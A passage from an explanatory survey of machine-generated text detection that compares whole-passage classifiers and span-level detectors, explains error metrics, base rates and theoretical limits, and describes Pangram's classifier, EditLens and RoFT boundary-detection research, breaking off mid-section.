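# Detecting machine-generated text: whole-passage classifiers, span-level detectors and how they compare

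## What a detector is asked to decide and how its errors are counted

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding, from a finished text alone, whether a language model wrote it. Universities run detectors on student essays, web platforms run them on reviews and posts, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web is now machine-written. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on screening web text, cites a count in which about 35% of the new websites published by mid-2025 were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted. A detector has no access to drafts, keystrokes or prompts, so it has to infer how a text was produced from traces in the wording.

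The two main kinds of detector are whole-passage classifiers, which give a passage one label or score, and span-level detectors, which mark the machine-written parts of a text. Their tasks are nearly the same when one author produced the whole text, but differ when a person wrote part of it and a language model wrote or rewrote the rest.

### One document and its correct labels

Suppose a document has 1,000 words in 50 sentences of 20 words each. A language model wrote words 401 to 600, which are sentences 21 to 30, and a person wrote the rest. Authorship switches between human and machine after word 400 and again after word 600, and these two points are called boundaries. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real documents have somewhat more tokens than words, but this example counts one token per word to keep the arithmetic simple.

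| Kind of label | Correct answer for the example document |
|---|---|
| Token | Tokens 401 to 600 machine, the other 800 human |
| Sentence | Sentences 21 to 30 machine, the other 40 human |
| Interval | One span, starting at word 401 and ending at word 600 |
| Whole document | Machine-generated if the labelling threshold is 20% or lower, human if it is higher |

The token, sentence and interval labels carry the same information here only because the model's passage starts and ends at a sentence break. If it had started at word 411, sentence 21 would be half human and half machine. Token labels would record the split exactly, but sentence labels would need a rule for mixed sentences. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep token labels alongside sentence labels.

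A document has no correct label until somebody sets a threshold, the share of machine-written words above which it counts as machine-generated. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) give a formula that labels a text "AI" if the ratio of machine tokens to all tokens is at least τ. The example has a ratio of 0.2, so it is machine-generated at τ = 0.1 and human at τ = 0.5. Both thresholds are defensible. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) suggests a limit of 10% for legal briefs and academic papers and perhaps 50% for homework, so the same 1,000 words would exceed the limit for a brief but not for homework.

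Some test designers define the classes in words instead of by a percentage. *MixDetect* (2026) has a task called Any AI, which separates purely human text from any text a model wrote or edited, and a task called Full AI, which separates purely machine text from everything else. The example document is a positive case in the first task and a negative case in the second.

Many datasets never state their threshold, which makes comparisons less reliable. Dycke and colleagues kept one simple detector fixed and varied only the threshold τ, from 0.1 to 0.5. The detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, defined below) changed by at least 0.07 on every dataset, and by as much as 0.8 on one. In two widely used datasets, they found documents labeled "AI" that contained no machine tokens.

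### How the two designs answer

A modern classifier usually starts from a backbone, a pretrained language model that turns the tokens into numerical features. A head, which is a small trained layer on top, reduces those features to one score. The operator then picks a cut, and the detector flags every passage that scores above it. The cut is separate from the labelling threshold, which determines a passage's true label. For the example document, a classifier returns one number, which does not single out words 401 to 600.

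A span-level detector often has the same kind of backbone with a different head. The head may score each token or sentence, or it may output the start and end of each machine-written stretch directly, in which case it is an interval detector. Comparing the share of marked words with the labelling threshold gives a document verdict. *MixDetect* does this with its word-level predictions. *IdeaLens* (2026) applies a variant to the commercial detector Pangram 4, which reports what fractions of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. A text counts as AI when the first fraction plus half the second reaches 0.5. The example document scores 0.2, so it does not count as AI. If a model had also polished the person's 800 words, and Pangram 4 classified them as AI-assisted, the score would be 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the document would count as AI.

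Locating machine text with a whole-passage classifier is harder, because one has to cut the document into fixed-length windows that the classifier scores separately, and each window holds less evidence than the whole document.

Before trained detectors became the usual choice, much of the field relied on zero-shot detectors, which use a language model's word probabilities and need no labelled examples. They exploit the fact that a language model tends to pick words that language models find likely. The simplest version averages the log-probability of each token under a model such as GPT-2 and treats a high average as a sign of machine authorship. DetectGPT compares the passage's probability with that of slightly altered copies, Fast-DetectGPT replaces the altered copies with a faster calculation, and Binoculars contrasts how predictable the text is to two related models. These methods can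 mistake human writing for machine text because people write predictable prose too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so machine editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. The experiment covered only detectors available in 2023, several of which relied on predictability directly or indirectly.

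### Counting the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written items that a detector wrongly calls machine-written. Recall is the share of machine-written items that it catches. An item can be a document, a sentence or a token, and both rates depend on which one is counted. Suppose a span-level detector marks words 381 to 580 of the example document. It catches 180 of the 200 machine tokens, for a token recall of 90%, and wrongly marks 20 of the 800 human tokens, for a token FPR of 2.5%. At the document level, with a labelling threshold of 10%, the same output is correct. Interval detectors are also scored by intersection over union, which is the overlap of the predicted and true spans divided by the total text they cover together. Tests of boundary-finding often measure the distance between the predicted and true switch.

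Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR, so neither figure means much alone. Researchers therefore fix the FPR and report recall at that rate. *IdeaLens* sets the threshold for each of its own detectors and several baselines so that exactly 1% of 80,000 human documents are wrongly flagged. *NormDetect* argues for an FPR of 0.1% on web platforms, where a writer can lose a review or an account because of a false flag, and says the rate should hold in every section of a site.

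A threshold's false positive rate (FPR) holds only on text similar to the text used to set it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an openly released Pangram model on control pages from the web, using a threshold set at 1% FPR on benchmark text. The model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Some control pages may contain machine-generated text, which would inflate both figures, though hardly enough to explain the second.

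F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for the machine class with the F1 for the human class. When machine text is common, a detector can get a high plain F1 by flagging everything. On Dycke and colleagues' benchmark with τ = 0.5, flagging every document gives an F1 of 0.743, which implies that about 59% of the documents count as machine-generated. Several open detectors scored exactly 0.743, with an FPR at or near 100%.

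AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR, does not depend on a score threshold. It equals the chance that a random machine-written item scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 means the detector ranks no better than guessing and 1 means it ranks perfectly. Because AUROC averages over every possible FPR, including rates too high for a school or website to tolerate, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch little machine-written text at 1% FPR.

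### Base rates

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know the chance that the flag is right. None of these measures gives that chance, because it also depends on how common machine-written essays are. Suppose a detector with 1% FPR and 90% recall checks 10,000 essays.

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate (FPR) checks 10,000 essays. If machines wrote 1,000 of them, it catches 900 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If machines wrote only 100, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so about 52% of its flags are wrong. The detector's recall, FPR and AUROC are the same in both cases, but its F1 drops from 0.90 to 0.62 because precision depends on the share of essays that are machine-written. Schnell does the same calculation for a detector with 95% recall and a 5% FPR. About 16% of its flags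 are right when 1% of essays are machine-written, and 95% are right when half are.

Schnell points out that a detector's "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection or the fraction of sentences that look machine-written. For the example document, a correct fraction would be 20%, while a correct probability that a model wrote some of it would be close to 100%. Even a true probability assumes a base rate, which may come from a test set split evenly between human and machine text rather than from the classroom in question.

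### Why short passages are harder

Most detector scores behave roughly like an average of small clues, one per token. Shorter passages give noisier averages, so the scores of human and machine text overlap more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this for three zero-shot detectors at a 5% false positive rate, setting a separate threshold for each length. Binoculars was the best of the three, with recall of 10.5% on passages of 10 tokens, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200. Recall for the plain log-probability score rose from 3.7% to 36% over the same range, and they estimate it would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%.

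Shortness also spoils the cut. If a cut gives a false positive rate α at length n₀, and the average human score does not depend on length, Janga and Zhan show that the rate at length n becomes

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves α in its upper tail (2.33 for 1%). A cut that gives 1% on long passages gives 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter. Binoculars fits the pattern: a cut set for 5% at 200 tokens flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. The log-probability score broke the other way, to 1%, because a model finds the opening words of any text hard to predict and short human passages therefore look less like machine output. That error is kinder to writers, and it leaves the detector nearly useless.

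Trained detectors do better on short text, at least when the material is familiar. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a detector built on the language model RoBERTa and trained separately for each length on scientific text had an AUROC of 0.874 at 25 characters and 0.999 at 200. These scores measure ranking in a single domain and don't show recall at a low FPR. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested got worse as essays shrank from about 300 words to 50, with RoBERTa losing least. Fitting the threshold to the text's length prevents some of the errors. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), a detector tested on Kazakh text flagged 26.9% of 50-word human passages at its default threshold. Training on shortened texts lowered that to 13.2%, and a threshold fitted to the input's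 length lowered it to 1.3%, with recall of 67.3%.

*SenFlow* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to individual sentences in mixed documents and reported average macro-F1 scores of 0.581 and 0.667, where guessing gives about 0.5. A span-level detector that judged each sentence of the example document alone would have to make fifty such decisions, each from 20 words.

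### The limit on any detector, and what more text does to it

The accuracy of the best possible detector depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, which total variation distance (TV) measures. TV is the largest difference, over all collections of possible texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the collection and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

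A detector amounts to one such collection, the texts that it flags. Its recall therefore exceeds its FPR by at most TV, whatever the cut. Plotting recall against FPR and taking the area under the highest curve this allows gives the bound that Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, derived in 2023:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6, and recall at a 1% false positive rate cannot exceed 11%. As language models write more like people, TV shrinks and every detector gets closer to random guessing.

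Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. TV depends on the amount of text, so it can be small for one sentence and large for many. If n sentences are drawn independently from the same source, their combined TV approaches 1 exponentially fast in n. They estimate that reaching an AUROC of ε takes on the order of (1/δ²) log(1/(1−ε)) sentences, where δ is the TV of one sentence, so halving δ roughly quadruples the text required. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two independent passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

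A toy model shows how recall rises with passage length. Each sentence gets a score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for human sentences or 1 for machine sentences. Summing the scores of n independent sentences from one author widens the gap between the two means to n but raises the standard deviation only to √n, so the means are √n standard deviations apart. At a 1% FPR, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean, so recall is Φ(√n − 2.33).

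| Sentences | Separation | TV | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 95% |

At four sentences the AUROC of 0.92 looks excellent, and the detector still misses nearly two thirds of machine text.

The example document breaks the assumption that all sentences share an author. If a classifier adds up all 50 sentences, the model's ten shift the total by only 10, against noise of √50, or about 7.1. The separation is 1.4 and recall at 1% FPR is 18%. A detector that knew to look only at sentences 21 to 30 would have a separation of 3.2 and a recall of 80%. A real span-level detector has to search for the span. If it tries all 41 runs of ten consecutive sentences, with a threshold strict enough that the whole search flags at most 1% of human documents, its recall is still at least 37%. In this toy setting,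 a span-level detector therefore beats a classifier on mixed text, though having to search can cut its recall by about half.

The other assumption is that sentences are independent, and its failure is harder to notice. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and tone, so each adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. If the correlation between adjacent sentences is 0.3 and fades with distance, 16 sentences are worth about 9 independent ones under Janga and Zhan's correction, and recall drops from 95% to roughly three quarters. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences by sorting them into groups, with dependence within each group but not between groups. The text required then grows with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence. Detection remains possible because longer text adds new independent groups.

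Longer text helps less when one trait runs through all of it. For example, a careful second-language writer who picks common words does so throughout. If every pair of sentences has a correlation of 0.3, however far apart they are, the separation never passes 1.8 and recall at 1% FPR never passes about 31%, however long the text is. Schnell makes the general point that more text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but its error is not guaranteed to fall to zero.

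Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses this variety among writers to derive a limit on recall. Each writer has their own distribution of text, and some are closer to machine text than others. If a university insists on an FPR of at most 1% for every student, recall cannot exceed 1% plus the TV between machine text and the student whose writing is closest to it. If that TV were 0.05, recall could be at most 6%, but the 0.05 is an illustration, and Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured the true value. It should depend heavily on the task, since a 500-word summary leaves writers far less room to differ than a personal reflection. Schnell cites one encouraging result from Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays for the Graduate Record Examination almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. They built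 the detectors only for that exam, using essays from it.

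## Pangram's classifier, a language model trained to sort whole passages

Pangram Labs, a company in Brooklyn, New York, sold a classifier that labeled only whole passages until it released Pangram 4, which also labels single tokens. The product makes a good example because the company's researchers have published its architecture, its training recipe and a first look at the network's internal features. The accuracy figures they give all come from the company's own tests.

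### From language model to score

A language model's last layer turns its internal features into a prediction of the next token. To make a classifier, engineers replace that layer with one that outputs the probability that a machine wrote the passage. *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Emi, Spero and Masrour, 2025) describes how the company did this for its entry in a detection contest, starting from Mistral NeMo, an open model with about 12 billion parameters.

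Pangram first cleans the text by removing invisible characters, collapsing repeated spaces and converting everything to lower case, which defeats some simple formatting tricks. A tokenizer splits the result into tokens, and the backbone computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Mistral NeMo reads from left to right, so the hidden state of the tenth token reflects only the first ten tokens. Only the last token's hidden state reflects the whole passage, and it is the only one passed to the head. The head multiplies each number in that hidden state by a trained weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability p.

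Training compares p with the passage's true label. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is −log p for a machine-written passage and −log(1 − p) for a human one. A human passage with p = 0.01 has a loss of 0.01, while one with p = 0.9 has a loss of 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes account for most of the adjustment. When Emi and colleagues choose which saved version of the model to keep, they count a false positive three times as much as a miss, so the loss for the human passage with p = 0.9 becomes 6.9.

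Retraining all 12 billion parameters would take a lot of computation, so Pangram uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, LoRA adds the product of a 5,120 × r matrix and an r × 5,120 matrix. With r = 16, for instance, LoRA trains 163,840 numbers instead of about 26 million. Training took about nine hours on eight graphics processors.

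The model takes at most 512 tokens, and the researchers crop anything longer. They hide between 15% and 75% of the tokens in about half of the training passages to keep the model from relying on stock phrases.

### A machine-written twin for every human text

Labelled passages are easy to collect, but it is also easy to choose them badly. If the human half of a training set consists of restaurant reviews and the machine half consists of essays on climate policy, a classifier can get every answer right by learning to label text about restaurants as human. The same problem arises when the two halves differ in length or vocabulary level.

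Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, train the classifier on human documents paired with synthetic mirrors. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, and for each one used in training, a language model writes a mirror with the same topic and length. For a review, the prompt includes the star rating, business name and word count. For a student essay, one prompt asks for a suitable title and a second asks for an essay with that title. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which brings the model's style closer to the human writer's and makes the pair harder to tell apart.

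If every human text is paired with exactly one machine text on the same topic, a text on any given topic is equally likely to be human or machine-written. The topic then doesn't help predict the label, so the classifier can reduce its error only by learning other differences, such as word choice or sentence rhythm. But the machine text, or mirror, matches the human one only in what the prompt passes on. A prompt that gives only an essay's title leaves out the odd personal facts in the original, and a classifier may learn to expect such facts from people. It is debatable whether that is a shortcut or a real trace of authorship.

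Pangram has to adjust its prompts by hand for each kind of text. Language models often open with a line such as "Sure, here is an essay", and Pangram removes these lines because the classifier would otherwise learn to rely on them almost entirely.

### Retraining on the mistakes

Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per kind of text, or 400,000 in all, and did not exceed 98% even with a million examples. An error rate of 2% is far too high for a detector that checks mostly human writing. Emi and Spero attribute the plateau to most examples being too easy. After a little training, the loss on these examples is close to zero, so they hardly change the weights.

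Their remedy is hard negative mining. "Negative" means the human class here, and the hard negatives are human texts that the classifier calls machine-written. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a first model on about 360,000 examples, including mirrors.
2. Run it on the large pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Sample up to 10,000 of these from each kind of text, about 80,000 in total, and generate a mirror for each.
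4. Add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set and retrain.
5. Repeat until a new model is no better than the last.

If the first model wrongly flags a lot of dry encyclopedia prose and the company adds only those human examples, the next model could learn that dry encyclopedia prose is always human. Adding a machine-written mirror of each article, as in step 3, means the model has to find a finer difference. Mining also saves money, because only the selected texts need mirrors.

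The company measured false positives on about 4 million human documents that it had kept out of the mining.

| Kind of text | FPR before mining | FPR after mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email (absent from training) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average of ten kinds | 2.29% | 0.02% |

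The drop in the last row is large, but most of these documents come from the same collections as the training texts. Email is a better test of unfamiliar writing, but the report contradicts itself there. Elsewhere, Emi and Spero give an FPR of 0.8% on company emails for a model with no email in its training set. They also write that performance on student writing did not change, although the table shows the FPR falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. The table has no recall figures, so it cannot show whether mining made the model miss more machine text.

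Pangram reported 99% accuracy on a separate benchmark of 1,976 documents. Of two commercial rivals, GPTZero missed 10% of the machine-written documents and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.2% of the human-written ones. Pangram's researchers generated the machine-written half with the same kind of prompts they use for training, which probably favours their model.

They also tested the 91 essays by non-native speakers from the 2023 experiment, and Pangram flagged none. With a sample that small, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%. In their larger test, which is more convincing, Pangram flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates learning English at Asian universities. Its training pool included 165,000 texts by learners of English, which may explain much of the difference from older detectors.

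The 2025 contest entry used mining in the opposite direction, to catch more machine text. The contest ran on RAID, a public benchmark with machine text from many generators, including old and weak ones such as GPT-2. Pangram's first model had few false positives but missed a lot of machine text. Emi and colleagues therefore picked the 50,000 machine-written texts with the largest error, added their 50,000 human counterparts and trained the model again. The new model came second overall on unaltered text and tied for first on text that the organisers had altered to fool detectors, even though the mined examples included no altered text. The researchers kept this version out of their commercial product because catching the older generators caused some extra false positives, and few people use those generators.

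### EditLens: how much did a model change?

Neither label of a yes-or-no classifier fits an essay that a person drafted and a model polished. Such essays are common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify the user's own text. The paper distinguishes heterogeneous mixed text, in which each word has one author, from homogeneous mixed text, in which a model has reworked a person's draft throughout. The 1,000-word example document is heterogeneous because a model wrote the 200 words in the middle and a person wrote the rest. If a person had written all 1,000 words and a model had then paraphrased them, the document would be homogeneous, and neither label would fit any single word.

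EditLens instead predicts how much a model's edits changed a text. To build training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit human texts, using one of 303 instructions for each text, such as fixing the grammar or rewriting everything in different words. They measured each change in two ways. For cosine distance, an embedding model turns the original and edited texts into vectors that represent their meaning, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Soft n-grams is the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. It measures similarity, so heavier rewriting lowers it, while only deleting text leaves it at 1.

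Two cut-offs convert the cosine distance s into a target score:

target = 0 if s ≤ low; 1 if s ≥ high; otherwise (s − low) / (high − low).

The low threshold is 0.03 and the high threshold is 0.15, so an edit with a distance of 0.06 gets a target of 0.25. The researchers chose the low threshold by inspecting tiny edits, such as an added comma, and the high one to best separate the heaviest edits from fully machine-written mirrors. The high threshold is small because a mirror keeps the topic of the original and so stays close to it in meaning.

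The model receives only the edited text, never the draft, in both training and use. Its best possible estimate is therefore the average distance from all the drafts that could have led to that text. A score of 0.4 means that texts like this one have typically undergone that much editing. This particular text may have undergone more or less, since a draft that needed two corrections and one that needed fifty could end up as the same paragraph and get the same score.

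The best version has a 24-billion-parameter backbone and a head that assigns a probability to each of four buckets of increasing change. The score is the average of the bucket midpoints (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1), weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.45, whereas taking the most likely bucket would give 0.375.

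Thai and colleagues tested these distances against human judgment. They showed three people with long experience of AI text 100 human passages, each with two edited versions of similar length, and asked which version had more AI edits. With the metric counted as a fourth judge, agreement (Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.67 for cosine distance, and it fell to about 0.5 after the researchers sorted the distances into buckets. This moderate agreement is tolerable for a training signal but gives little reason to read much into a difference of 0.1 between two essays.

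The researchers then compared EditLens with other detectors on sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. Macro-F1 here averages three classes.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | F1 on AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens (cosine) | 0.904 | 0.868 |
| GPTZero | 0.727 | 0.509 |
| Pangram's earlier yes-or-no model | 0.695 | 0.432 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.568 | 0.610 |
| Binoculars | 0.501 | 0.374 |

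EditLens had an advantage on the main test because it had trained on 60,000 examples from the same kinds of text and the same three generators. Its macro-F1 dropped to 0.866 on emails and 0.850 on text from Llama 3.3, neither of which appeared in training. Both scores are still well above those of the other detectors on the main test.

Other experiments tested whether the score follows machine style or editing in general. One round of AI editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38 on average, but lowered the score of texts that were already machine-written by only 0.05. When human experts edited machine text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. Both results suggest that it follows machine style. A more everyday test applied nine standard edits from the writing assistant Grammarly to 197 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and summarising or adding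 detail produced the highest.

Some of the cues are individual words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that *notably* appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and *consequently* 21 times as often. A model that takes the words themselves as input can use such cues, which the study's 14 stylistic measures missed.

A single score still combines how much of a text a model touched with how heavily the model edited it. *MixDetect* calls these scope and intensity, and multiplies them to get the overall amount of AI editing. The example document, with 20% of its words fully machine-written, has a total of 0.2, and so does a text that a model polished throughout at an intensity of 0.2. These totals correlate at 0.913 to 0.939 with EditLens scores, so EditLens measures the overall amount well, but a teacher would probably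 want to treat the two texts differently.

Pangram has released two small EditLens models for researchers, one built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on a much smaller RoBERTa model. On texts that were either fully human or fully machine-written, from the same sources as the training data, their macro-F1 scores were 1.000 and 0.997. The backbone mattered much more on a broader set of 10,000 texts, where the Llama version missed 6.2% of the machine writing and the RoBERTa version missed 28.8%, compared with 0.7% for the commercial Pangram 3.2. Of the 91 essays by non-native English speakers, the Llama version wrongly flagged 5, the RoBERTa version 9 and Pangram 3.2 none.

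### Windows and four labels in the 3.x versions

Pangram 3.0, introduced in December 2025, added EditLens to the product and replaced the single AI label with four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated (Pangram, 2025). Light assistance covers grammar fixes and translation, and moderate assistance covers added detail or restructuring. The company conceded that drawing the lines is "more of an art than a science". In its test on human-written essays, Pangram 3.0 labeled 0.14% as lightly AI-assisted and 0.0064%, about 1 in 15,000, as fully AI-generated.

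A long document needs several verdicts, and Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, the model card for the January version, describe how the system produces them. The model reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. For longer documents it works in two passes:

1. It scores overlapping windows of a fixed size across the whole text.
2. It marks places where the score is uncertain or where neighbouring windows disagree, and scores smaller windows there.
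3. It transfers the window scores to sentences and groups neighbouring sentences with similar scores into segments.
4. It merges similar segments and removes isolated outliers.

Users see only the final segments, which do not overlap. Each has a label, a score from 0 to 1 and a confidence level. The system also combines the segments into three fractions, human, AI-assisted and AI-generated, which sum to 1 (Spero, 2026, *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide*). If the system placed both boundaries of the example document correctly, it would report 80% human and 20% AI-generated.

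A classifier run over windows can therefore locate machine text, but only at a resolution of about 75 words, according to Emi and colleagues. The example's 200-word machine passage is long enough to locate, but a single 20-word machine sentence is not, and short alternating stretches of human and machine text may be labelled AI-assisted. A segment may therefore get that label because a model polished all of it or because a model wrote some sentences and left the rest alone.

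Scores from different versions are not comparable. To illustrate version 3.0, Pangram asked ChatGPT to make the language of a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro more vibrant. The result scored 0.79 and was labeled moderately assisted. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, rescaled the score in May to put the label boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so 0.79 now means AI-generated. Researchers using the open Llama model in the vocabulary study above set their boundaries at 0.16 and 0.63.

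Much of the work on these versions went into keeping up with new language models. Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, announced a modest gain in recall that February. By May, the company reported that text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. Pangram (2026) said version 3.3 was more than four times better at detecting Claude Opus 4.7 and caught twice as many texts from commercial humanisers, tools that rewrite machine text to make detectors classify it as human. Version 3.3 also fixed a fault that caused the later parts of machine-written documents over 2,000 words to be classified as human.

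Between versions 3.1 and 3.3, the false positive rate fell from 3.50% to 0.49% on poetry and from 0.03% to 0.02% on academic writing. The miss rate fell from 2.8% to 1.5% on a sample of chatbot answers, but rose from 0.69% to 0.93% on the RAID benchmark. Masrour and colleagues advise against trusting public benchmarks as a measure of current performance, since any company can train on them. Their figures come mostly from long prose, and they warn that bullet lists, manuals, templated writing and dense equations produce more false positives.

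### What the features inside the model contain

In June 2026 the company examined the hidden states of Pangram 3.3.2 (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026, *Seeing in Pangram Space*). The researchers ran human and machine documents through the model and saved the 5,120 numbers it produced at every second layer. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on those numbers. If a probe can recover a property of a document, the numbers at that layer encode it in an easily accessible form.

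A probe trained to tell human from machine text was 83% accurate after layer 2 and 100% accurate at layer 24. The researchers think the early accuracy reflects vocabulary alone, since detectors that only count words also do fairly well. The 100% score comes from about 100 test documents drawn from the same sources as the training data, so it mainly shows that the two classes are easy to separate on text from those sources.

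More surprisingly, documents also clustered by the family of model that wrote them, though Pangram 3.3.2 had received no labels for this in training. A probe picked the correct family out of six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) 91% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The 2025 contest model had a second head to name the generator, but the company had long since dropped that task. Good detection doesn't seem to require separating vendors. Pangram 3.2 was better than 3.1 at telling human from machine text in the company's internal tests, but its vendor clusters were blurrier and the accuracy of its vendor probe fell after layer 12.

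The classifier often scored humanised text as more human than the machine text it came from, but a probe on its hidden states correctly separated human, machine and humanised text 98% of the time. The final step, which reduces thousands of features to one score, lost some of the information that distinguishes them.

### One detector per generator

If generators leave such distinct traces, training a separate detector for each might be worthwhile. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) tried this with 21 generators in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*. They trained 20 open language models to recognise their own output and added a detector for GPT-4.1 nano, whose weights are not public. They classified a text as human only if all 21 detectors scored it below 0.5.

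The ensemble of 21 detectors judged 71.3% of texts correctly. Its recall was 98.8%, but its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 61% of the human texts. Each additional detector adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detectors made independent mistakes, a false positive rate (FPR) of only 4.4% each would produce that result. With six detectors, one per family of models, accuracy rose to 80.6% and the implied FPR fell to about 38%. An existing open classifier reached 88.0% accuracy on the same test set.

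One detector trained on all 21 generators together did far better, with a "token-level accuracy" of 99.6%, the share of the test set's 100 million tokens that it labeled correctly. The researchers built it on Phi-4, a 14.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and trained only the head. The head scores each token using that token's hidden state joined to the hidden state of the final token.

Every document in the test set is entirely human or entirely machine-written, so the figure doesn't measure how well the detector finds machine-written words in a mixed text. All the tokens in a document have the same label, and each prediction uses the final token's features, which summarise the whole document, so the detector can give every token the same verdict. Long documents also count for more. A detector that got a 1,900-token article right and a 100-token comment wrong would have a token-level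 accuracy of 95%, although it had judged only half of the documents correctly. The two ensembles' scores are based on whole texts, so even within this study 99.6% and 71.3% measure different things.

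## RoFT and SemEval-2024, finding one switch from human to machine

A classifier run over windows locates machine text only roughly. Research on finding the exact point of change began with a narrower problem, in which a person writes the opening of a text, a language model continues it to the end, and the detector has to find where the model took over. Such a text has one boundary, so the detector only has to output one number, the boundary's position.

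### A guessing game

*RoFT* (Real or Fake Text; Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) turned this problem into an online game. A player sees a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person always wrote the first sentence, and after each later one the player decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. The round ends when the player answers "machine-generated". Choosing the first machine-written sentence earns 5 points, and choosing one n sentences later earns 5 − n, with a minimum of zero. Choosing a human-written sentence earns nothing.

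*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports results from students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania, who played the game with news articles, presidential speeches, short stories and recipes. Most of the continuations came from versions of GPT-2. In 21,646 guesses, the players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, against 10% for chance. When a passage contained machine text, 72.3% of guesses landed on a machine-written sentence, so players guessed too late more often than too early, which the scoring encourages. Some students noticed that they could always pick the tenth sentence without reading anything, which earns about 1.5 points a round if boundaries are evenly spread. Random guessing earns 1.31, and the players whose guesses the researchers kept averaged 2.08.

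As a check, the researchers included passages that switched to an unrelated news article. Players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on these, so part of the difficulty comes from the game itself, in which players must commit before they see the rest of the text. One group of students, who received a guide to typical machine errors and extra course credit that depended on their score, improved as they played, while a group that received a fixed amount of credit and only basic instructions did not.

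### Accuracy, soft accuracy and squared error

Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, tested automatic systems on 8,943 RoFT passages. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo continue the same human openings, which gave them 6,940 further passages called RoFT-chatgpt. They used three measures, where y is the number of the true boundary sentence and ŷ is the predicted one:

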